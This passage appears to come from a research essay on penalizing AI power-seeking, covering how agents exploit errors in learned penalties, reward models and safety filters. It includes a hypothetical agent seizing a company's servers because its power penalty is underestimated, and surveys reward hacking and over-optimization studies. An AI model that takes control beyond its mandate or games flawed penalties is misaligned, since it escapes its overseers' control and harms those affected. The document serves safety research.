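Suppose an agent's task is to speed up a company's software. In 99% of the plans it might come up with, it rewrites code. These plans get a reward between 0 and 1, and their exact and estimated penalties are both 0.2. In the other 1%, it takes control of the company's servers. These plans get a reward of 2 and have an exact penalty of 5, but their estimated penalty is only 0.1. With a penalty weight λ of 1, a server plan has an estimated score of 1.9, while the best rewriting plan scores 0.8. The agent therefore takes over the servers whenever it comes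 up with a plan to do so, even though that plan's true score is −3.

The error does damage because the plans with a large underestimate of the penalty also earn a high reward. Averaged over all plans, the estimated penalty is off by only 0.049, and if it were too low by that amount for every plan, the agent would still prefer rewriting code. If the server plans earned no reward, the underestimate would rarely matter, because those plans would score −0.1, lower than most rewriting plans.

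The correlation between reward and underestimation across all plans is a poor measure of this danger. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the underestimates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-reward plan out of 1,000 is underestimated by only 0.16 on average. A correlation can also look reassuring when the highest-scoring option is bad, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of recommendations. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an answer that a language model produces only 2% of the time has the highest learned reward, mainly because of a spurious feature.

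### Why high reward and underestimated power might coincide

Plans that earn much more than usual are rare, so an estimator trained on a reference policy's behaviour may have seen few of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Chasing the Tail* for language models trained on learned rewards. The standard training objective multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the top-scoring tenth of answers gets 86% of the probability. They calculated that a reward model that ranks the best answers in reverse order can look acceptable under weak optimization, but results collapse as optimization gets stronger. A model that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible result. Their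 analysis covers errors in the reward, but errors in a penalty would also matter most for the plans that training makes most likely.

A second reason is that power often helps an agent earn reward, as the theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest, and the plans that bring the most power are also the ones whose AUP penalty can be underestimated the most. The link between power and reward isn't guaranteed, however. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a counterexample in which the action that brings more POWER is less likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. For example, an agent with a small job may lose more time acquiring servers than it saves by using them.

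In a third case, learned models estimate both the reward and the penalty. If both models miss that a plan takes servers from other teams, the reward estimate leaves out the harm to the company and the penalty estimate leaves out the control the agent gained. The error in the plan's score is the overestimate of the reward plus λ times the underestimate of the penalty. If λ is 1 and each error has a standard deviation of 1, the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.41 when the errors are independent and 1.90 when their correlation is 0.8.

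There is good evidence that language models share mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that their mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Using models from different companies may not reduce this overlap much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found about the same correlation across providers as within one. These studies compare models doing the same job, so they don't show how often a reward model and a power estimator would fail on the same plan.

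Checking whether models disagree doesn't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that when models all overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are exactly those that accurate models would give a better answer.

High-reward plans don't necessarily have underestimated power. If the reference policy already did the task well, the highest-reward plans are common in the training data, and their penalties may be the most accurate. Errors in reward and power can also cancel, because a model that exaggerates how much a plan would accomplish may overestimate both. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a negative correlation, and a correlation of −0.8 reduces the standard deviation of the combined error to 0.63.

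### Contamination and amplification

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze a similar problem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, with a filter instead of a penalty. A system draws N candidate outputs independently from a reference policy and discards those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. They call the result safety hacking if this candidate is actually unsafe.

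They separate two causes of unsafe choices. Contamination is the presence of unsafe candidates among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the increase in the chance of an unsafe choice when the system picks the accepted candidate with the highest reward instead of picking one at random. A filter with very little contamination can still give bad results if the few unsafe candidates it accepts have the highest rewards.

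For any reward level t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. Wachi and colleagues prove that

Pr(unsafe choice) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

The first term is the probability that no accepted safe candidate has a reward above t. The second is the probability that no accepted candidate of either kind does. The difference is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe candidate has a reward above t and no accepted safe one does. In that case, the system must choose an unsafe candidate. Swapping A and B gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe choice, and so an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe one.

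Suppose 1% of all candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe candidate. If t is the highest safe reward, Ψ_A(t) is zero and Ψ_B(t) is 0.01, so the probability of an unsafe choice among N candidates is at least 1 − 0.99^N. This is about 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. By the same calculation, an agent in the server example that compares 100 independently drawn plans would take over the servers about 63% of the time.

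The unsafe candidates don't have to outscore every safe one. The probability of an unsafe choice approaches 1 as N grows if there are thresholds t_N for which

N · Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N · Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted candidates above the threshold. The condition holds if safe candidates become much rarer than unsafe ones at high enough rewards.

Average accuracy offers little protection against unsafe choices. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, one of which is unsafe and is generated with probability ε. The root-mean-square errors of the safety and reward models are both proportional to √ε, so they can be made arbitrarily small by reducing ε. But when the system chooses among N candidates, it makes an unsafe choice with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in 10,000 and the filter's threshold is 0.95 on a scale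 from 0 to 1, the safety model's error is below 0.01, but with about 46,000 candidates the system makes an unsafe choice 99% of the time.

In a simulation illustrating amplification, 39% of candidates were safe and accepted by a filter, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the remaining 60% were rejected. Among accepted candidates, the true reward was 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The learned reward added normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. As the number of candidates grew from one to 8,192, choosing by learned reward raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0.023 to 0.9996 and lowered the average true reward from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe rate near its original level.

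The unsafe candidates were chosen because their errors were larger. Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 are safe and accepted, and the best of them typically has a learned reward of about 1.5. Only about 80 are unsafe and accepted, but the best of these typically reaches 2.6. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the unsafe candidates' standard deviation to 0.2, the rate of unsafe choices fell to zero by 32 candidates. With contamination unchanged, comparing more candidates then made the system safer.

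Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*, which they summarize as "scale beats shift." Suppose a score s is the true quality r plus a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ(r) depends on r. The log-probability of a very high score is then roughly −s²/(2σ(r)²), so the size of the errors matters more than the true quality. The highest scores come from the quality level with the largest errors. If that level is below average, choosing the top scorer from enough candidates is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this kind of selection failed, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

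For a power penalty, this suggests checking whether errors are larger for plans that give the system more power, especially if the estimate can go below zero.

### The same candidates under two reward models

Wachi and colleagues also tested language models on 714 prompts from three collections used to test whether models comply with harmful requests. For each prompt, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. They counted a response as unsafe if a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, labeled it unsafe.

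An unsafe choice can occur because no safe response passed the filter, or because an unsafe response outscored every safe one that did. The table separates these two causes. Its percentages exclude cases where no response passed, and rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sums.

| Filter and reward model | Candidates | Only unsafe responses passed | Unsafe response outscored safe ones | All unsafe choices |
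|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

With more candidates, at least one safe response was more likely to pass, so the first kind of failure became rare. With Beaver, the second kind increased by more than the first fell, so failures rose overall. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed this trend. The responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were the same, so the difference must come from how the two reward models ranked the accepted responses.

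Whether choosing the highest-scoring response raises or lowers the risk depends on where the reward model ranks the unsafe responses. Suppose ten responses pass the filter and one of them is unsafe. Choosing at random gives a 10% chance of picking it. Choosing the top-ranked response raises that chance to 100% if the reward model ranks the unsafe response first, and lowers it to zero otherwise. Beaver gave high scores to unsafe responses more often than to safe ones, while Skywork did the opposite.

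The reward models' training is a likely explanation, although Wachi and colleagues did not test it. The Beaver model comes from the project that Dai, Pan and colleagues describe in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked annotators to rank responses independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings alone and a separate cost model on harm. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by contrast, describes reward models meant to capture general preferences, including safety. A designer who adds a power penalty usually splits the objective as Dai and colleagues did, with a task reward that doesn't account for power and a separate estimate of power. If the estimate misses a gain in power, the task reward won't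 penalize that gain either.

The increase with Beaver was modest compared with the simulation, where unsafe choices became almost certain. It is also partly due to the percentages leaving out prompts for which no response passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, this excluded 14% of prompts when there was one candidate but only 1% when there were 256, so the percentages for 256 candidates include more prompts for which most responses failed. Comparing against a random choice among the accepted responses controls for this. In the Llama Guard experiment, choosing by Beaver's reward did increasingly worse than random choice as the number of candidates grew. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" choices may have been harmless.

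Other evidence suggests that this failure is uncommon, at least with a few dozen candidates. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four top-scoring responses were less accurate on average than the full set. All six involved writing code. These tests had no safety filter and measured correctness, so they don't show how often a power estimate would be too low for high-reward plans.

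### From a filter to a power penalty

The bounds also apply to a subtracted penalty if the definitions change. In this case every plan passes, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated score, R − λP̂. A plan is unsafe if its true score, R − λP, is below zero, meaning that doing nothing would have been better under the exact penalty. The proof requires only that the agent picks the highest score from N independent candidates, so it still applies if Ψ_A(t) and Ψ_B(t) refer to safe and unsafe plans with an estimated score above t. Contamination is then the share of unsafe plans that appear better than doing nothing, and amplification is the extra chance that the agent picks one of these plans because it looks for the highest score.

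A partial underestimate affects a filter and a penalty differently. Suppose the estimated penalty for taking over the servers is 1.3 instead of 0.1. A filter that accepts anything below 1.5 lets the plan through, and the plan's reward of 2 beats every rewriting plan. Subtracting the penalty lowers the plan's score to 0.7, so with 100 plans to choose from, it almost always loses to a rewriting plan. But a filter that works correctly excludes a dangerous plan whatever its reward, while a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If the reward for taking over the servers were 6, the agent would choose it even with a correctly estimated penalty of 5. The fault would then be in λ or the task reward rather than the estimate.

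In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply a subtracted penalty to language models by picking the response with the highest r − λc, where r is a learned reward and c is a learned cost. They choose λ to keep the average learned cost within a budget. This average is taken over a distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^((r − λc)/β). As λ rises, the average falls at a rate of Var(c)/β, so a simple search finds the right λ.

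The same calculation for the true cost c\* gives a less reassuring result. As λ rises, the average true cost falls at a rate of

Cov(c, c\*)/β

where the covariance is over the responses the system currently favors. If the learned cost is unrelated to the true cost among those responses, raising λ doesn't make them safer at first. If the covariance is negative, raising λ makes them more dangerous, even though the average learned cost still falls. For a power penalty, c is P̂ and c\* is P, so the designer needs P̂ to track P among high-reward plans in particular.

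Raising λ has no effect if the learned cost misses the harm entirely, as with a learned value of zero in Simsir and colleagues' method. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm observes the violations and raises λ forever, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, raising λ reduced harm as estimated by a separate learned cost model. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings were nearly the same at a λ of 0 as at values above the calibrated one. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. It's also possible that the separate cost model shares errors with the one used in training, so raising λ lowered both estimates more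 than it lowered actual harm. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Wachi and colleagues' bounds also apply only to an agent that draws complete plans independently from a fixed distribution and scores each one once. Many planners instead use the scores of earlier plans to decide which to try next, and training a policy changes its distribution of actions. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such feedback could amplify errors more, but their theorems don't cover it. The bounds also don't show whether the highest-scoring plans are mostly safe or unsafe.

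## Whether stronger planners and wider search exploit more

More capable agents may exploit a learned penalty more because they consider more plans, so they are more likely to come across one whose power the estimator badly underestimates. This argument assumes that the estimator makes separate errors on the extra plans and doesn't improve along with the agent.

An agent can be more capable because it compares more plans, looks further ahead, has trained for longer or predicts the effects of its actions more accurately. The evidence differs for each. Most of it concerns language models that optimize learned rewards and robots that plan with learned models, and almost none comes from power penalties.

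### Comparing more plans

In the example with one safe action and 20 risky ones, the chance that at least one risky action looks better than the safe one is 66%. With 100 risky actions it rises to 99.5%, but it rises more slowly if the errors are correlated across actions:

| Risky actions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
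| 20 | 66% | 35% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 57% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 81% | 26% |

Power estimates for small variations on one plan probably have highly correlated errors, so comparing 1,000 variations on ten plans may exploit errors little more than comparing the ten. But correlation doesn't make any single estimate more accurate. When the shared error is a large underestimate, nearly all the risky actions look safe at once.

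The example also adds only risky actions, but a wider search normally finds better safe plans too. In Wachi and colleagues' simulation, comparing more candidates made the system safer when safe and unsafe candidates had errors of the same size.

A more accurate estimator can offset a wider search. If errors are independent and normally distributed, halving their standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.40 keeps the chance at 5.2% when the number of risky actions rises from one to 100. The standard deviation has to fall to 0.30 for 10,000 actions and 0.24 for a million. Heavy-tailed errors have to shrink much more. If the chance of an underestimate larger than x falls as x^−2.5, the errors have to shrink about sixfold for 100 actions and 40-fold for 10,000.

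### Planners that refine their plans

Many planners use the scores of earlier plans to decide what to try next, rather than drawing every plan at random. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of action sequences, keeps those with the best scores and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this method with world models, networks that predict the results of actions. The planner minimized a predicted cost, the distance between the predicted end state and the goal, so an underestimated cost plays the same role as an underestimated penalty.

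The planner compared 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, and the researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task that required the agent to go through a door to another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the 30 rounds.

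When the planner compared 900 sequences in each round instead of 300, success rose from 39% to 45% on this task but fell from 64% to 59% on a task where a robot arm moved a cube. Repeated refinement seems to have reduced success more than wider search did.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the door task to an error in the training data, where the recorded positions changed only half as much as the positions in the images. After they fine-tuned the world model on corrected positions, the same planner's final plans failed on only 5% of the problems it had solved earlier, and its final success rate rose to 82%. This is good evidence that the estimator's accuracy determined how much harm the search did. The harm also varied widely between settings. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, but in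 the other six it failed on at most 8%.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. Over 90 optimization steps, the planner's optimism about its plans nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, while the plans' actual results stopped improving.

Search does not always exploit a learned estimate this way. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that picks teams of characters for the computer game Heroes of the Storm. The program uses tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices, and a learned estimate of each team's chance of winning. The search went well outside ordinary play. 63% of its teams contained a combination of three characters that was rare in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams.

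To measure the effect of the estimator's errors, the researchers built simulated worlds in which they knew every team's true strength. The errors lowered the search's win probability by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6). But when they retrained the estimator inside such a world, the search did not systematically overrate its own teams. It underrated them by 0.6 points on average, which was not clearly different from zero.

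This may be because the teams were unusual without being completely new. Only one of the 17,200 teams contained a trio that never appeared in the training data. The estimator was also well calibrated. An earlier version was overconfident because it used statistics that included the outcomes of the games it was learning to predict. Search against that version raised the estimated chance of winning while independent models rated the teams lower.

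Results for language models also depend on the quality of the verifier that checks the answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares search guided by a learned verifier with repeated sampling of answers. Guided search did better with one sample, but in one setting repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Guided search still improved with more samples, but more slowly, so the verifier limited the benefit of extra search without making it harmful.

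*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that sampling many answers and having the model check them keeps working better at larger scales. Comparing answers helps the model locate errors, so a larger pool can improve the checking as well as the search. An estimator that scores each plan separately would not get this benefit.

### Looking further ahead

A deeper search gives the agent more steps at which to select actions with underestimated penalties. Suppose that at every step an agent has five actions with the same true score, and that the errors in their estimated penalties are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8. Ignoring the floor at zero, the lowest estimate is too low by 0.93 on average. Over nine steps, the estimated total penalty of the best-looking sequence is too low by an average of 8.4. The number of sequences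 grows exponentially with depth, but in this case the underestimation grows only in proportion to depth.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. If the agent can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, a world model is unexploitable only if it ranks every policy correctly or if all policies have equal value in the model or in reality. Under a more lenient definition, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation. These theorems show that misranked policies exist, but not that a planner will find them.

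The effect of planning depth can be small. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the reward several planners predicted with the reward they received. The planners overestimated it by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. The comparison is rough because the 10-step figures include more world models. Most of the overestimate was already present at 10 steps, and the paper attributes this to how the value function was fitted. It found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer exploited the model more than sampling did.

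Planning more steps ahead can also make a particular sequence of actions harder to find. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one of ten actions is right at each step. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one when it is three steps long, but only a one in ten million chance when it is ten. An exploit that required a precise sequence of actions would be just as hard to find by random search.

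They added just three steps of planning to an algorithm that had learned a policy and a value function without a planner. The value function then overestimated returns in nearly every environment, and the average score on one set of simulated robots fell from 1.46 to 0.67. The algorithm's world model predicted the next states about as accurately as that of a rival algorithm that usually benefited from planning, so inaccurate predictions don't explain the result.

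Taking the lowest of ten value estimates, along with some minor changes, reduced the overestimation and raised the score to 1.54. Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimation to training the value function on data that the planner collected, with targets that assumed the actions of a separate policy. A frozen penalty estimator like SafeLife's wouldn't develop new errors this way.

### Training for longer

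*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of how results change with more optimization. The researchers measured how much a language model's answers actually improve as it optimizes a learned reward. Asking people to rate so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimized GPT-3 models for a smaller reward model's score and recorded the gold model's score.

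They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. They fitted these curves, with separate values of α and β for each method:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The original model's gold score is zero. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means an earlier decline.

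The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The distance grows very slowly with the number of answers, n, because d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaks at 100 answers, it returns to zero only at about five million. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the curve's formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve continues to hold, the gold score falls back to zero after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to peak. Training past the peak can therefore undo the gains much sooner than drawing more answers can.

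Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between learned and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. This is evidence, from only two model sizes, against the idea that a more capable agent automatically exploits more.

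The curves describe learned rewards, so their values of α and β don't carry over to power penalties. The gold model was also built much like the models that learned from it, and may share errors with them that the experiment could not detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warned about adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model. Their language models were not capable enough to do this, and the curves may not hold for models that are.

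In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue from case studies that newer models' abilities can "supercharge" the exploitation of flawed objectives. But they collected the cases because the behaviour was surprising, so the cases can't show whether exploitation becomes more frequent as models improve.

### Better knowledge of the world

A more capable agent may also be better at predicting how much power an action brings. This can make it safer if it learns the auxiliary Q-functions itself, because a better learner leaves fewer errors to exploit. But if the penalty comes from a separate, frozen estimator, the agent's better knowledge doesn't change P̂. The agent still maximizes R − λP̂, so it has no reason to avoid an action even if it knows the true penalty is higher than P̂.

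Even with a fixed penalty, though, a better model of the world can prevent accidents. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested how different errors affect a planner that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. The planner estimates each plan's safety margin, which is how far the plan is from breaking a rule. The margin is negative if the plan breaks the rule.

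| What the planner used | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest true margin from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margins and dynamics | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Learned margins | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Margins learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Exact margins with added noise | 3.94 | 1.00 |
| Exact margins, but the wrong speed in the dynamics model | 0.23 | −0.27 |

Errors in the margins made the planner too cautious to reach the goal. An error in its dynamics model, which predicts its movement, made it confident in plans that broke the rules in three of five runs. A better dynamics model would have made the planner safer here.

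The noise probably made the planner cautious because the planner judges a plan by its worst step. If eight steps have equal true margins, the study's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.35, makes the smallest margin look about 0.5 too low on average. AUP's absolute values can have a similar effect. But the study doesn't show that errors in a learned constraint are generally safe. A network that failed to recognize an obstacle would give a positive margin to plans that pass through it. The study also tested only a small two-dimensional task, and the sizes of the different errors were not comparable.

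### The capability theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a formal version of the argument from capability for an agent that knows exactly what outcomes each policy leads to and maximizes a proxy for the designer's true reward.

The theorem compares two ways of acting without information about what the designer wants. The first is to follow a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment either. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, will probably fall over. The best expected true reward from such a policy is V₀. The second is to use full knowledge of the environment to maximize a reward unrelated to the designer's. This could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognizable, so the best expected true reward, V̄, may be close to zero. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these two values.

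To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the unrelated one. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with the given probabilities of heads, and it reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the designer must specify many safe outcomes in case most of them are unattainable.

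The bound is not always prohibitive. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, it comes to about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The paper bases its argument on much larger numbers. It suggests that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, including all the agent's future observations, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

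The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward but still assumes that the groups are independent. Both versions assume that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. They also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment and that the proxy scores only outcomes. AUP doesn't fit the last two assumptions, because it learns its auxiliary Q-functions from the environment and penalizes actions. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an AUP agent becomes catastrophic once it is capable enough.

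The paper also proves a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on the number of bits in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit gives better results than V₀ at some level of optimization. The agent weighs the proxy reward against how far its policy departs from choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem does not guarantee that the designer can find the right level of optimization.

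### Testing search against accuracy

Whether a stronger agent exploits a penalty more depends on how much its search grows relative to the estimator's accuracy on the plans it finds. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the same search went from harmful to mostly harmless when the world model became more accurate. To test this for a power penalty, an experiment would need to vary both the search and the estimator's accuracy, in an environment small enough to compute the exact penalty by value iteration.

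The researchers could train several penalty estimators on different amounts of data and freeze them. They would run agents against each one, separately varying the number of plans, the planning depth, the length of training and the accuracy of the agent's dynamics model. For every chosen plan, they would record P, P̂ and the task reward. They would also run each agent with the exact penalty, because a stronger agent might gain more power by finding plans whose reward justifies a larger penalty. Any increase in P beyond that seen with the exact penalty would come from the estimator's errors.

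If P rises with the strength of the search at every level of estimator accuracy, the argument from capability holds over the range tested. If P rises only when the estimator is less accurate, the results would show how accurate an estimator has to be for a given agent. The researchers should also improve the agent and the estimator together, giving each the same increase in computing power, because developers who can build a stronger agent can usually build a better estimator too. Experiments that strengthen only the agent can't show which of the two improves faster.

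## Harm and power-seeking classifiers used as training penalties

A designer who can't estimate attainable utility can train a classifier to recognize harmful or power-seeking behaviour and penalize whatever it flags. This penalty is easier to check than AUP, because people can label the behaviour that the classifier lets through. Researchers have tried it in text games and language-model training, and some compared the learned penalty with one based on correct labels. Most of this work concerns harm in general, and only one set of games has labels for power.

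### From labels to a penalty

People, or another AI model, first label a collection of actions or texts. The classifier learns from these examples to output a score f(s, a), which is higher when action a in situation s is more likely to deserve the label. The designer then chooses a threshold τ and a penalty weight λ, and lowers the agent's Q-value for any action with a score above the threshold:

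Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[ f(s, a) > τ ]

The last factor is 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The designer can also subtract the penalty from the reward, in which case the agent has to learn from experience which actions are penalized. In both cases, the classifier produces the estimated penalty P̂, and the closest thing to an exact penalty P is the one that correct labels would give.

A classifier learns from labelers' judgments of an action, often made after reading a sentence or two, rather than from what happens afterward, as an auxiliary Q-function does. Suppose an agent asks a company's IT department for administrator access so that it can fix a printer. A classifier may give the request a low score because it reads like routine office work, but an exact AUP penalty would be large because the access would help the agent pursue many other goals. Even a classifier that reproduces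 its labels perfectly can therefore underestimate power. Unlike a Q-function, a classifier has the advantage of not learning from its own estimates of later states, so errors can't spread backward from one state to another.

### The artificial conscience of Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested such a penalty in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking actions that harm or help someone and rating their severity from 1 to 3. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

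The penalty came from a language model fine-tuned to classify short moral scenarios. It received only the agent's action, written as a sentence beginning with "I," so it couldn't take the situation into account. The researchers set λ to 10, which in effect banned any action the classifier flagged. In other runs, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward instead. They also ran both versions with the true labels:

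| Where the penalty applies | Labels | Harm to others per episode | Share of the game's points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Q-values | Learned | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Q-values | True | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward | Learned | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward | True | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The learned penalty on Q-values reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its table.) A penalty based on true labels reduced harm by 96%. The learned penalty achieved about two fifths of the possible reduction when applied to Q-values, and about half when applied to the reward. In three of the 25 games, the agent did more harm with the learned penalty on Q-values than with no penalty.

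The gap between learned and true labels doesn't by itself show that the agent exploited the classifier. When the researchers tested the classifier on actions generated along the expert walkthroughs, it scored an immoral action higher than a harmless one only 72.5% of the time, and they set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless actions. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, it would have caught only about a third of immoral actions. A 39% reduction is no worse than one would expect from such a classifier.

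The agents were also weak optimizers. They trained for 15,000 steps and earned less than 4% of the available points, so better agents might have found more of the classifier's errors.

### Power-seeking labels in MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar penalty to 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its labels cover ethical violations, such as deception and theft, and four kinds of power: physical impact, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. The power labels measure how much influence the player exerts in a scene rather than attainable utility, so a player who collects keys to every building but never uses them could have a low power score.

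Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the experiment on ten of the games. An agent trained only for points had a total power score of 164, on a scale where random play scores 100. Training with the artificial conscience reduced this to 106 and ethical violations by a similar proportion. The agent's share of the available points fell only from 29.7% to 27.7%.

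They also tested agents that ignored points and each tried to minimize one kind of power or violation. Some chose actions using a classifier, and others used the true labels. The power scores below are again relative to random play.

| | Trained for points | Trained with artificial conscience | Guided only by a classifier | Guided only by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical power | 173 | 109 | 89 | 56 |
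| Money | 151 | 113 | 92 | 39 |
| Influence on well-being | 164 | 104 | 90 | 64 |
| Social influence | 167 | 102 | 58 | 31 |
| Share of points earned | 29.7% | 27.7% | 11.9% | 13.1% |

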